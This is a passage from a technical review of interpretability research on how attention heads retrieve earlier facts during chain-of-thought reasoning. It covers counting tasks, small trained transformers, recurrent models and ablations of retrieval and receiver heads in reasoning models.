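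The 98% figure is inflated because the researchers selected passages for which Qwen wrote correct, complete and consistently numbered lists, and a visible number makes the position easy to read. With more varied passages and lists, the method was right 58.9% of the time for Qwen (46% without CoT) and 71.8% for Gemma (40% without CoT). With unnumbered bullets, it was right 69.4% and 56.7% of the time, respectively. Listing therefore seems to make the running count clearer even without numbers, though by much less than the 98% suggests. However, the comparisons use different layers and different kinds of position in the text.

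A model doesn't necessarily use a count that can be read from its internal vectors. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) describes models whose vectors encode a count in directions that have no effect on the scores of the output digits. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) likewise attributes miscounting to a failure to route information correctly. In the counting study, pushing the vector at the last record towards a higher or lower count didn't reliably move direct answers in the intended direction. The experiments that copied or zeroed vectors are therefore better evidence about CoT than the measures of compactness. They suggest that written steps help partly by giving the model a record of its progress, and not only by helping it find the next fact.

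### Learning to count from scratch

The researchers also trained two small transformers, each with four layers of eight heads. The input was three target characters followed by 256 shuffled characters from Shakespeare, of which between one and ten matched a target. One model learned to give the count directly, and the other learned to list each match, without numbering, before giving the count. After 10,000 training steps, the listing model was right 95% of the time and the direct model 21%.

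Broad retrieval developed in the direct model's first layer and targeted retrieval in the listing model's last layer. The listing model learned another pattern before targeted retrieval. At step 400, one head already gave 27% of its attention from each listed character to the separator just before it, while the model's highest targeted score was only 0.006. At that step, the researchers could read the total from the model's vectors every time if they supplied a correct list. When the model wrote its own list, it gave the right total only 12% of the time and wrote a perfect list 2% of the time.

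The model's vectors held the total of a finished list long before the model could output that total. Nearly all of its improvement in accuracy and nearly all of its targeted retrieval came after step 400, but timing alone doesn't prove that one caused the other. The researchers also changed the training objective at step 1,500, from predicting the whole text to predicting only the list and answer.

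Ablation gave modest support for a causal role for the heads that search the input. The listing model named the next match 68.2% of the time with its top eight targeted heads zeroed, compared with 77.3% when other heads from the same layers were zeroed. The direct model got 7% of its totals right with its top four broad heads zeroed, compared with 15% when control heads were zeroed. A larger effect came from zeroing a head that reads the separator before each listed character, which lowered the listing model's accuracy from 95% to 45%. Accuracy stayed at 79% or higher when any one of three other heads in that layer was zeroed. The listing model therefore relies on a head that reads its own list as well as on heads that search the input. Each result comes from a single training run.

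The small model used the same sources as the large ones. Zeroing its vectors at the matching characters in the input lowered its accuracy on the next match from 96% to 21%, while zeroing those at the list so far lowered it to 79%. Zeroing the vectors at the matches in the input had no effect on its accuracy on the final total, but zeroing those at the list lowered it from 95% to 59%.

### Lists of identical items

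*Long-context Language Models Are Not Good At Retrieval Without Enough Steps* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) also supports the idea that finding several matching facts takes several written steps. Models that did almost perfectly on standard retrieval tests struggled when several items matched, and only CoT prompts with enough steps solved the problem.

Chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning often fails to help when the items are all the same. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) asked models to count lists such as "apple, apple, apple". With 21 to 30 items, Qwen2.5-7B was right 13% of the time when it answered directly and 11% when it wrote out steps. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 49% to 34%. When the researchers divided the list into short parts and had the models write down a count for each,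 accuracy rose to 61% for Qwen and 54% for Llama. CoT alone did help a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy rose from 52% to 95% on lists of 51 to 60 items.

In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan (2026) found a similar limit when they had models count repeated symbols. Reasoning versions often used several times as many tokens as the ordinary versions but could not count much further, and sometimes counted less far.

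A likely reason is that a head can look for the record that follows Seoul but has nothing to distinguish one apple from the next. Dividing the list into parts gives the head distinct positions to look for. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote the count for one part, its attention peaked at the end of that part, and when it wrote the total, it attended mainly to the counts it had just written. Hasani and colleagues then zeroed the vectors at the end of each part, and the model became much less likely to write the correct count for that part.

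Counting distinct records is also simpler than most reasoning. The records have the same form, and the model has to fetch them in the order they appear in the passage. In a word problem, the model has to decide which fact it needs and then combine it with others. Computing the targeted score requires knowing the correct next record in advance, so to use it on word problems, researchers would have to label the facts that each step needs.

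## Small transformers trained to reason in steps, and models with limited retrieval

When researchers design a task and train a small transformer on it, as with the one that learned to count, they can know exactly which fact each reasoning step needs. Such models are also simple enough to show why step-by-step reasoning would need retrieval. Proofs about recurrent models address the same question for models with limited retrieval, since these keep only a fixed-size summary of what they have read. Experiments then test how far the answers hold in larger recurrent and hybrid models.

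### A head that steps through the input

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on tasks that a programmer would solve with a loop. The loop keeps a running result, or state, and updates it with each input item $x_t$:

$$s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

In the parity task, the items are bits, and the state is 0 if the number of 1s so far is even and 1 if it is odd. Each training text contained the input, an end marker and then every state in order, so the states formed a chain of thought.

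Take the string 1011. If we ignore a token that names the task, the bits are at positions 1 to 4 and the end marker is at position 5. Suppose the model has written the first two states at positions 6 and 7 and now has to write the third:

1. The head in the first layer attends to the end marker and copies its position, 5.
2. The first feed-forward network works out where the next bit is. The latest state is at position 7, so the bit is at 7 − 5 + 1 = 3.
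3. The head in the second layer attends to position 3 and copies the bit, which is 1.
4. The second feed-forward network combines this bit with the latest state, also 1, and the new state is 0.

The same procedure produces all four states:

| Step | Latest token and its position | Position of the next bit | Next bit | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | End marker (counts as 0), 5 | 5 − 5 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
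| 2 | 1, at 6 | 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, at 7 | 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, at 8 | 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 1 |

Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement of two heads an iteration head. The heads retrieve only from the input. They don't need to retrieve the previous result, because it is the latest token and so is already in the residual stream where the model computes the next result. In ordinary prose, an earlier result may be several words or sentences back, in which case a head has to retrieve it.

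The trained models' attention matched this description. Accuracy stayed perfect when the researchers forced each head to attend only to the predicted position, but it fell almost to chance when they removed the first head's attention to the end marker or the second head's attention to the next item. Each layer had only one head, so no other head could compensate, and the same intervention might do much less damage in a large model.

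Cabannes and colleagues also showed that the model's retrieval was separate from its calculation. They trained a model to copy bits, then retrained only its second feed-forward network on parity. The retrained model reached 100% accuracy within 20 passes through the data, using the same heads as before to find each bit. Ablations of large models have given much less clear evidence of this separation.

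But parity doesn't require an iteration head. A one-layer transformer also learned to write the correct states, so it must have used another method. Some models with small internal vectors even did better when they gave the parity directly, without CoT, because a head can average all the bits at once. On a task where the order of the items matters, with $s_t = s_{t-1}x_t + 1$ modulo 11, two-layer models with CoT clearly outperformed both one-layer models with CoT and two-layer models without it.

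### Several steps before the next word

A transformer can also chain several retrievals without writing anything between them. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a six-layer model, again with one head per layer, to find paths in trees with 16 nodes (*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning*, 2024). The prompt lists the connections in the tree, then a goal and the root, and the model has to write the path from the root to the goal. It got 99.7% of 15,000 new trees right.

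Suppose node 7 is the root and leads to nodes 3 and 5, node 3 leads to 9, and 9 leads to the goal, 12. Before writing the first step, the model has to work out whether 3 or 5 leads to 12. The simplest way is to work backwards from the goal. The first layer prepares for this by copying the start of each connection onto its end, so that the token for 12 also contains 9. It also copies the goal to the position where the model will write its answer.

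The second layer's head then finds the connection that ends in 12 and copies 9. The third layer's head finds the one that ends in 9 and copies 3, which comes directly after the root. The researchers call these deduction heads. They do the reverse of induction heads. Where the prompt contains "A B", a deduction head starts from B and retrieves A.

Each retrieval uses one layer. The model uses one of its six layers for preparation, so it can climb at most five connections from the goal before it writes the next node.

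Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with causal scrubbing, which replaces an internal value with one that should mean the same thing if the hypothesis is right. For example, the third layer's head should write the node two connections above the goal, so they replaced its output with its output on a different tree that had the same node in that position. These substitutions preserved nearly all of the model's performance on paths of up to five connections. This is stronger evidence than zeroing a head would give, because it tests what information the head's output contains as well as whether the model needs it.

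For longer paths, the model also starts climbing from other nodes at the same time and stores the partial paths at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas. When the researchers replaced the contents of these positions with those from another tree, predictions changed little for paths of up to five connections but considerably for longer ones. As a fallback, the model favours children of the current node that have children of their own. In the example, this would favour node 3 over node 5 if 5 were a dead end.

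This model therefore depends on retrieval for multi-step reasoning even though it doesn't write out the intermediate results of its search. A model using CoT would still need retrieval, but it could make one retrieval per written step and reuse the same heads each time, so the number of layers would no longer limit the length of the chain.

Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only prompts that listed the connections from the leaves up to the root. Their model also had separate tokens for a node at the start and at the end of a connection, which makes the matching easier than in natural language.

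### Intermediate results without words

Some newer models produce a sequence of internal vectors instead of written steps, a method known as latent chain of thought. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studies one such method, CODI. During training, a model learns both to write out its steps and to answer after a fixed number of vectors, six in this study. The training also pushes the model's internal state just before the answer to be the same in both cases.

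Their main model had three layers with two heads each. Its task was a version of the iteration-head study's task, with $s_t = s_{t-1}x_t + 1$ modulo 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, and the answer is 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which is 16 modulo 50.

On problems of this length, Liang and Pan could read the intermediate result, but not the last input, from the six vectors. The model seems to copy the last input directly from the question when it produces the answer. The two sources are therefore separate, so Liang and Pan could block one without the other, a control the Mistral experiment lacked. They prevented the answer position from attending to the six vectors and the markers on either side of them, but left the question visible. Accuracy on problems the model had previously solved fell from 100% to 3.8%. When they left only the second of the six vectors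 visible, accuracy was 97%, and with only the sixth it was 28%.

They also swapped vectors between two problems that had the same last input but different intermediate results. Replacing the first vector changed the answer to the other problem's answer in 80.1% of cases, while replacing the fifth did so in only 0.5%. This is probably because a change to the first vector carries over to the later ones, whereas a change to the fifth leaves correct copies of the result in the first four.

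This works only for short chains. With four or more updates, the researchers could usually read only the last one or two intermediate results from the vectors, and giving the model up to 20 vectors didn't reliably change this. Liang and Pan explain that the model often doesn't need the earlier results. For example, multiplying by 10 modulo 50 gives only five possible values, so much of the earlier information no longer affects the answer. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and lose information in this way.

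With a prime modulus such as 41, no update loses information and every earlier input still matters. In this case, accuracy dropped sharply and the last intermediate result was no longer readable. But transformers that wrote out their states learned the task modulo 11, which is also prime. The comparison is loose because the models and training differed, but it fits the idea that a written chain helps partly by giving each result its own place in the text.

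### Why written steps can't replace retrieval

Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, prove that a model with very limited memory can't, in general, make up for weak retrieval by storing results in a written chain. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads one token at a time and updates an internal state of fixed size. A transformer stores keys and values for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text.

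Their main example is deciding whether a graph is a tree, meaning that exactly one path connects every pair of nodes. For a graph with $n$ nodes, the theorem states two things:

- A transformer of constant size, with numbers of about $\log n$ bits, can solve the problem with a CoT whose length is proportional to $n$.
- An RNN whose memory is $o(n)$ bits, meaning that it grows more slowly than $n$, can't solve it for large $n$, however long its CoT is.

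In the proof, two people, Alice and Bob, share the work of running an RNN. Alice has a secret string of $n-2$ bits and draws one node for each bit. She connects each node to hub 0 if its bit is 0 and to hub 1 if its bit is 1. Bob picks two neighbouring bits and adds a connection between their nodes.

If Alice's string is 0101 and Bob picks the second and third bits, he connects a node on hub 1 to a node on hub 0. This joins the two halves of the graph into a tree. If the two bits were equal, both nodes would be on the same hub, and connecting them would create a loop. The graph is therefore a tree exactly when the two bits differ.

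Alice runs the RNN on her part of the graph and sends Bob its state. Bob continues from that state with his own connection. If the RNN always gets the right answer, he can restart from the same state with each other pair and learn whether the bits differ in all $n-3$ neighbouring pairs. The state must therefore contain at least $n-3$ bits, which is impossible if the RNN's memory grows more slowly than $n$.

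Chain of thought doesn't help the RNN because the RNN writes it after reading the graph. Bob produces every word of it from Alice's state and his own connection, so the chain of thought can't restore anything the state has lost. A transformer can look back at the original tokens.

CoT does make RNNs more powerful in other ways. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory (PSPACE ⊄ P/poly), Wen and colleagues prove that a constant-size RNN can solve some problems only with CoT.

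They also prove that adding retrieval removes the gap. An RNN with CoT can carry out any computation that takes polynomial time if it can search its context for patterns, or if it has a single transformer layer on top. In the proof, the RNN uses its chain of thought as working memory. It writes each change into the text, such as "17 1 17" to record that cell 17 now contains a 1, and searches for that entry when it needs the cell again.

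The kind of retrieval matters too. If the RNN could only look up which token follows a given token, it still couldn't find, say, the 40th token in a text where every second token is the same symbol, because nearly every lookup would return that symbol.

### What the proofs and small models leave open

The theorem applies when the input is long relative to the model's memory. A school maths problem is short, and the proof doesn't rule out an RNN storing all of it. The theorem also compares a model without attention to one with it. A transformer with 50 heads masked still has hundreds of others that can read the whole text, so the proof doesn't predict the result of such an ablation. Finally, the theorem is about what some choice of weights could compute, not what a model will learn in training.

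Wen and colleagues trained small models to tell whether a graph is a tree. Without CoT, neither the transformers nor Mamba, a modern RNN, learned the task. CoT helped both, but Mamba's accuracy fell sharply as the graphs grew from 16 to 64 nodes. All the models were almost perfect when they could write search queries and receive the results. Mamba with one added transformer layer did about as well as a transformer.

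In a more realistic test, three models of about 1.3 billion parameters used CoT to answer multi-hop questions from HotpotQA. The researchers kept 350 questions that all three answered correctly when the prompt contained only the two necessary paragraphs. As they added up to six irrelevant paragraphs in random order, the recurrent model's accuracy fell most, and a hybrid with four attention layers did much better. When the two necessary paragraphs always came last, accuracy stayed stable for all three. The recurrent model therefore had trouble mainly when the facts were further back, and longer text alone didn't cause the drop.

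Experiments on small transformers show that training can produce an iteration head or a deduction head, but the tasks leave out most of what makes language difficult, and a large model may solve similar problems in another way. Researchers still have to intervene in large recurrent and hybrid models to find out whether retrieval matters for their reasoning.

### Disabling heads in hybrid models

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, compared transformers with state-space models, the family of recurrent models that includes Mamba. In both, they found pairs of heads that retrieve in two stages. On a multiple-choice question, a gather head collects information about each option into the newline token at its end, and an aggregate head in a later layer uses these summaries to select an option.

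The researchers ranked the heads by disabling them one at a time while the model looked up values in a short dictionary, such as the number listed beside "scallops". They then disabled the top-ranked heads together on other benchmarks, including GSM8K and BBH, a collection of difficult tasks, most of which need several steps. The knowledge score is an average over six benchmarks that require little retrieval from the prompt. In Zamba2, a hybrid with mostly recurrent layers, the researchers disabled only attention heads. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

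| Model | GSM8K, 0 heads disabled | GSM8K, 10 | GSM8K, 20 | BBH, 0 | BBH, 20 | Knowledge, 0 | Knowledge, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.7 | 17.4 | 9.1 | 38.2 | 27.7 | 60.5 | 58.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.3 | 21.7 | 9.4 | 45.1 | 29.2 | 68.5 | 64.8 |
| Zamba2-2.7B | 57.4 | 24.7 | 6.5 | 30.6 | 17.4 | 66.8 | 62.6 |
| Zamba2-7B | 60.5 | 40.1 | 27.6 | 33.0 | 28.9 | 70.6 | 67.5 |

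With 60 heads disabled, Zamba2-7B solved only 7.2% of the GSM8K problems. Its intact recurrent layers could still carry a summary of the text forward, but this evidently wasn't enough. The hybrids also provide better evidence than the Llama models, whose scores were suspiciously low before any heads were disabled. By comparison, the intact Llama-3.1-8B solved 82% of a sample of GSM8K problems in tests by Ma and colleagues.

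The researchers didn't ablate random heads as a control. The stable knowledge scores show that the models hadn't broken down completely, but those benchmarks only compare the probabilities of ready-made answers, so a model that can no longer write a coherent solution could still do well on them. The researchers also didn't compare answers with and without CoT.

Their MMLU results are relevant to direct answers. Disabling 20 heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 68.1% to 38.1%, whereas Mistral's direct answers on MMLU had held up when 50 retrieval heads were masked. The difference may come from how the researchers chose the heads. An aggregate head attends to the newline after an option rather than to the letter the model is about to write, so Wu and colleagues' copying score would not count this attention. If Mistral has such heads, the original experiment could have missed them.

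How much a single head matters depends on what else remains in the model. Bick and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B down to 18 layers, with only one head in each of the last two layers. The smaller model still scored 66% on MMLU, but removing either of those two heads lowered its score to chance. In the full model, removing the same aggregate head lowered accuracy on 20-entry dictionaries from 85.6% to 62%, so other heads evidently also contributed.

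When the researchers disabled 30 heads in Llamba-8B, a purely recurrent model, its MMLU score fell only from 60.7% to 58.1%. They attribute the small drop to retrieval being spread over many weaker heads. The experiment can't show whether the model's reasoning is equally robust, because Llamba was not trained on maths and scored only 11.0% on BBH before any heads were disabled.

### Keeping only the retrieval heads

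In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2026), the same researchers reversed the ablation. They kept a transformer's top-ranked attention heads, replaced the others with recurrent ones, and trained the hybrid to imitate the original model. If reasoning depends on attention mainly through a few retrieval heads, the hybrid should reason almost as well as the original.

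| Attention heads kept | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B, dictionary | Qwen2-1.5B, GSM8K | Qwen2-1.5B, dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.1% | 13.2% | 26.8% | 16.0% |
| 5 | 30.0% | 90.0% | 35.3% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 99.0% | 40.5% | 100.0% |
| 20 | 34.0% | 99.3% | 40.5% | 100.0% |
| All, with the same training | 35.8% | 99.4% | 42.6% | 100.0% |

In both models, keeping ten attention heads (2% to 3% of the total) recovered 87% of the gap on GSM8K between having no attention heads and having all of them. The results table includes no hybrid with ten random heads, so part of the gain might come from having any attention at all.

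The hybrids with no attention heads could barely use the dictionary, but they still solved 70% (Llama) and 63% (Qwen) as many maths problems as the versions with every head. This is consistent with the limits of the theorem, since a short word problem may fit into a recurrent state even when a long list doesn't. Retraining also changes the result. Disabling 20 heads in the finished Llama-3.2-3B cut its GSM8K score by about two-thirds, while replacing every attention head in the smaller Llama and training it again cut its score by less than a third.

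## Reasoning models that read back their own long traces

In most of the ablations so far, the models wrote a few sentences before answering. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens first, often checking their work and sometimes starting again. Partway through such a response, most of the text in the context is the model's own, which means much of the retrieval must be from its earlier steps. Experiments on these models show that later text depends on certain earlier sentences, but they show less clearly which heads attend to those sentences and whether those are retrieval heads.

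### How much one sentence changes the answer

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model with 1,920 heads that learned to reason from the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1. It used one correct and one incorrect response to each of ten competition maths problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. The 20 responses averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

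In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first arrived at 5 × 4 = 20. But the leading 6 is 0110 in binary, and its first zero doesn't count, so the right answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model proposed converting the number to decimal instead. It got 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ and therefore has 19 binary digits.

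To measure how much a sentence matters, the researchers had the model finish the response 100 times with the sentence in place. They also had it start 100 times from just before the sentence, so that it wrote a new one there, and kept the runs in which the new sentence had a different meaning. If $A$ is the final answer after the original sentence $S$, and $A'$ the final answer after a replacement $T$, then

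$$\text{counterfactual importance of } S = D\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $T \not\approx S$ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. Suppose the model only ever answers 19 or 20, and it answers 19 in 80% of the runs with the original sentence and 30% of the runs with a replacement. The importance is then 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. If the two percentages were equal, it would be zero.

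In the hexadecimal problem, the model's chance of success declined over sentences 6 to 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13. Across all the responses, sentences in which the model planned or expressed doubt had higher importance than those in which it calculated or recalled facts. The same pattern appeared in R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

Calculations score low even though the answer depends on them. Once the model has decided to convert the number to decimal, it will probably do similar arithmetic in most runs, so replacing one line of it changes little. The researchers also tried making the model answer immediately after each sentence. Calculations mattered most by that measure, but it missed the importance of sentence 13 because the model had not yet done the work that the sentence proposed.

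Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including everything the model writes differently as a result. So a plan could matter just by shaping the next sentence, even if no attention head attends to the plan after that.

### Blocking attention to one sentence

To isolate the direct effect, Bogdan and colleagues left the text of a response unchanged and stopped every head in every layer from attending to one sentence. They then compared the model's predictions for each later token with and without the block. If $P_t$ is the normal prediction at token $t$, and $P_t^{-j}$ the prediction with sentence $j$ blocked, the effect on a later sentence $s_k$ is

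$$\frac{1}{|s_k|}\sum_{t \in s_k}\log D\big(P_t,\,P_t^{-j}\big)$$

The model can still read the question and all its other steps, and it writes nothing new during the test, so errors can't build up.

In the hexadecimal problem, the model first reaches 419,430 in sentence 32. Blocking that sentence had a marked effect on sentence 46, where the model decides to check its calculations, and on sentence 59, where it has recalculated the number and writes "That seems correct." The model raises the possibility of a leading zero in sentence 12, and blocking that sentence affected sentence 66, where the model suggests that leading zeros don't count. The model therefore seems to draw on text it wrote as many as 54 sentences earlier, perhaps partly by copying the phrase "leading zero."

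The researchers blocked each sentence in turn, so the sentences serve as controls for one another. General disruption might explain why blocking a sentence has some effect, but not why the effect is largest on a related sentence much later. However, these links come from a single response that the researchers chose as a case study.

The results of blocking and resampling agreed only loosely on which sentences affect which others. Their rank correlation averaged 0.20 across the 20 responses, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, and was positive in 19. Bogdan and colleagues consider this correlation substantial, given that resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects. They also acknowledge that blocking a sentence gives the model inputs unlike those it normally processes.

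### Heads that return to the same sentences

The blocking test covers all heads at once, so it can't show which of them read the earlier sentences. Bogdan and colleagues looked for these in the attention patterns. For each head, they averaged the attention from every token in one sentence to every token in another, giving a value $\bar{A}_{ij}$ for each later sentence $i$ and earlier sentence $j$. The attention that sentence $j$ receives from the rest of the response is then

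$$v_j = \frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{i \in I_j}\bar{A}_{ij}$$

where $I_j$ is the set of sentences at least four after $j$. A receiver head is one that concentrates this attention on a few sentences. The researchers measured the concentration by kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far from the rest. In its standard form, for $n$ sentences with mean $\bar{v}$,

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (v_j-\bar{v})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (v_j-\bar{v})^2\right)^2}$$

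If five sentences receive 0.1% each and five receive 0.3% each, the average is 0.2% and the kurtosis is 1. If nine receive 0.1% each and one receives 1.1%, the average is still 0.2%, but the kurtosis is about 8.1.

A head's kurtosis was fairly stable across problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between the values from one half of the problems and those from the other. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. But the figure for randomly selected heads was 0.45, so much of this agreement isn't specific to receiver heads.

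Receiver heads attended most to plans, doubts and checks, and little to calculations. Resampling a sentence tended to affect later sentences more if these heads had attended more to it, but the correlation was only 0.22. A sentence's position also complicates the comparison, because later sentences share attention with more of the preceding text.

Bogdan and colleagues didn't compare receiver heads with retrieval heads, and the two definitions tend to pick out different behaviour. A head that fetches a different number for each calculation would spread its attention over many sentences in a response, so its kurtosis would be low. The receiver score also ignores nearby sentences, which often contain the numbers that a calculation needs. For example, when the model added 1,536 to a running total of 417,792, it had written that total in the previous sentence. A head could still meet both definitions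 by repeatedly copying words from a few important sentences.

It is also unclear whether training for reasoning produces receiver heads. On the same responses, the reasoning model's receiver heads gave the sentences they favoured most 1.8 times as much attention as the base model's did, but there was no such difference between R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model.

### Disabling receiver heads

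Bogdan and colleagues tested the ablation on 32 maths problems that the 14-billion-parameter model solved between 10% and 90% of the time, running each problem 16 times. They disabled the 128, 256 or 512 heads with the highest kurtosis. As a control, they disabled the same number of other heads in each layer, which matters because this model's receiver heads are more common in late layers. The intact model was right 64.1% of the time.

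| Heads disabled | Share of all heads | Control heads (%) | Receiver heads (%) | Excess loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 13% | 52.7 | 48.8 | 3.9 |
| 512 | 27% | 37.3 | 27.7 | 9.6 |

Disabling 128 heads from either set did not significantly lower the score. At 256, the two sets' scores were too close to tell apart. The difference was significant only at 512 (p = 0.02), and even there, disabling the control heads caused a drop about three-quarters as large.

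The control at K = 512 is also imperfect. In some late layers, more than half of the heads counted as receiver heads, so the researchers used the layer's lowest-kurtosis heads as controls. Where receiver heads made up 60% of a layer, a fifth of the layer's heads were in both sets. The overlap probably makes the excess loss look smaller than it is, but selecting controls by kurtosis also meant that they were no longer random in those layers.

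Receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than other heads, but there is little evidence that a few of them are critical. Disabling 7% of this model's heads had no clear effect, whereas masking 5% of Mistral's heads, chosen by retrieval score, halved its accuracy on school maths problems. The comparison isn't exact, since the models, problems and interventions all differ. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that a long response gives a model many chances to correct errors or compensate for missing heads, which would limit how much errors compound.

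A small follow-up on an internet forum disabled 20 receiver heads in each of two DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and repeated the resampling test. Plans became more important to the answer and calculations less so, whereas disabling 20 random heads lowered the importance of most kinds of sentence. The test used a single maths problem, 12 runs and one random set of heads. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their importance measure becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten usable replacement sentences, so 12 runs are barely enough even if the model never repeats itself. The result justifies a larger test but is too weak to show what receiver heads do.

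### The steps that a final solution draws on

Many reasoning models finish with a short solution that summarizes their reasoning. Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNPO*, looked for heads that attend to the essential reasoning steps while the model writes this solution. They tested the 1.5 and 7 billion parameter versions of R1-Distill-Qwen on 300 fairly easy maths questions. Three other language models labelled each step as essential or redundant, and the researchers kept only the steps on which all three agreed.

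If $F$ is the set of tokens in the final solution and $s$ the set in one step, the score that a head gives the step is

$$S_s = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{m \in F}\sum_{n \in s} A_{mn}$$

where $A_{mn}$ is the attention from token $m$ to token $n$. The researchers then paired every essential step with every redundant one in the same response, and counted how often the essential step scored higher. With two essential steps and three redundant ones, there are six pairs, so a head that ranks five of them correctly scores 83%. Most heads scored 50% or less, which is no better than chance, but the best one reached 95% in the smaller model and 96% in the larger. Nie and colleagues call the high-scoring heads key-focus heads. They were mostly in the middle and later layers.

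The researchers removed the steps that the best head attended to, instead of disabling these heads. They took responses with correct answers to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, deleted 30% of the steps, and had the model write a final solution from the rest. Deleting the lowest-scoring steps had little effect, but deleting the highest-scoring ones lowered pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds. Because the model still had the question, this is useful evidence about retrieval from its own text. The evidence also extends to harder problems than those the researchers used to find the heads.

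However, a solution that repeats the answer would probably attend heavily to a step that states it. Deleting that step would make the problem harder simply because the answer was gone. The experiment would be more informative if it kept every statement of the answer and deleted only the steps that led to it.

These heads may well include retrieval heads. A final solution repeats numbers and phrases from the reasoning, so a head that copies them would attend to the steps containing them. But the score adds up attention whether or not it falls on the word the model is writing, so heads that gather information in other ways would also score highly.

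Nie and colleagues used the attention of three key-focus heads to train models to reason more briefly. Across six maths benchmarks, the smaller model's average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 61.8%, and its responses became 61% shorter. Most of this improvement didn't depend on the heads, since similar training without the attention scores raised accuracy to 62.2% and roughly halved the length. Adding the scores shortened the average response further, from 4,046 tokens to 3,114, and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

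### Limiting how far back a head can read

A third approach leaves every head working but restricts what some of them can read. A transformer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache, which becomes very large during a long reasoning trace, so engineers try to shrink it. One method keeps the full cache for some heads and only the first few and most recent tokens for the others.

Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?*, trained a model to find out which heads need the whole text. They gave each head a gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that mixes two versions of its output:

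$$\text{output} = \alpha \cdot \text{output}_{\text{full}} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{output}_{\text{local}}$$

The full version attends to all the earlier text, while the local version attends only to the beginning and the recent tokens. Du and colleagues froze the model's weights and trained the gates on 3,000 maths problems the model could already solve. The training rewarded correct final answers and penalized high values of $\alpha$, so a gate stayed high only if lowering it led to wrong answers. They call the heads with the highest gate values "reasoning-critical heads".

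They report that this method can shrink the cache by 20% to 60%, depending on the model and task, with almost no loss of accuracy. Even at 60%, about two-fifths of the heads keep their full cache, far more than the few per cent that usually count as retrieval heads. Part of the gap arises because heads share keys and values in groups of four, or seven in one of the models, so the method has to keep a whole group's cache even if only one head in it needs the distant text.

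The paper also tests DuoAttention, an earlier method that keeps the full cache for heads selected on an artificial recall task. It worked fairly well on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but much worse on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which reasons at length. The two models had scored almost the same on a programming benchmark before compression. With DuoAttention, the reasoning model often ran out of tokens before reaching a solution.

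Du and colleagues attribute the failures to the choice of heads, because DuoAttention selects retrieval heads rather than heads that keep the reasoning on course. This suggests that heads selected for simple recall aren't enough for long reasoning, but it doesn't show that retrieval and reasoning depend on different heads. DuoAttention's list could include most of the heads that reasoning needs, and the few it lacks could cause the failures. DuoAttention also doesn't use the copying score of Wu and colleagues, so its list may differ from theirs. Measuring the overlap would require comparing the lists head by head.

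Restricting a head in this way is less drastic than zeroing it, because the head can still process recent text. But the method can't separate the effect of losing the question from that of losing the model's earlier steps, because in a trace of several thousand tokens, a restricted head loses access to most of both. The head can still read the last few sentences, where a short chain of thought, such as those in Llama-3-8B's closed-book answers, has its intermediate results. The experiment therefore tests whether reasoning depends on reading distant text, whatever its source.

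### Heads that appear during post-training

If long reasoning needs special attention heads, training a model to reason might create them. *Thinking Sparks!* looked for such heads in versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained to reason by distillation, supervised fine-tuning, or group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's responses, and supervised fine-tuning trains it on worked solutions. GRPO has the model try each problem several times and reinforces the better attempts.

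The researchers compared the model's internal activity on two prompts, one beginning in the style of a reasoning model and the other in the style of the original model. They estimated the importance of each connection between components from how much the signal it carried differed between the prompts and how strongly that difference affected the model's prediction. The most important connections formed a circuit. A head counted as emergent if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the original's.

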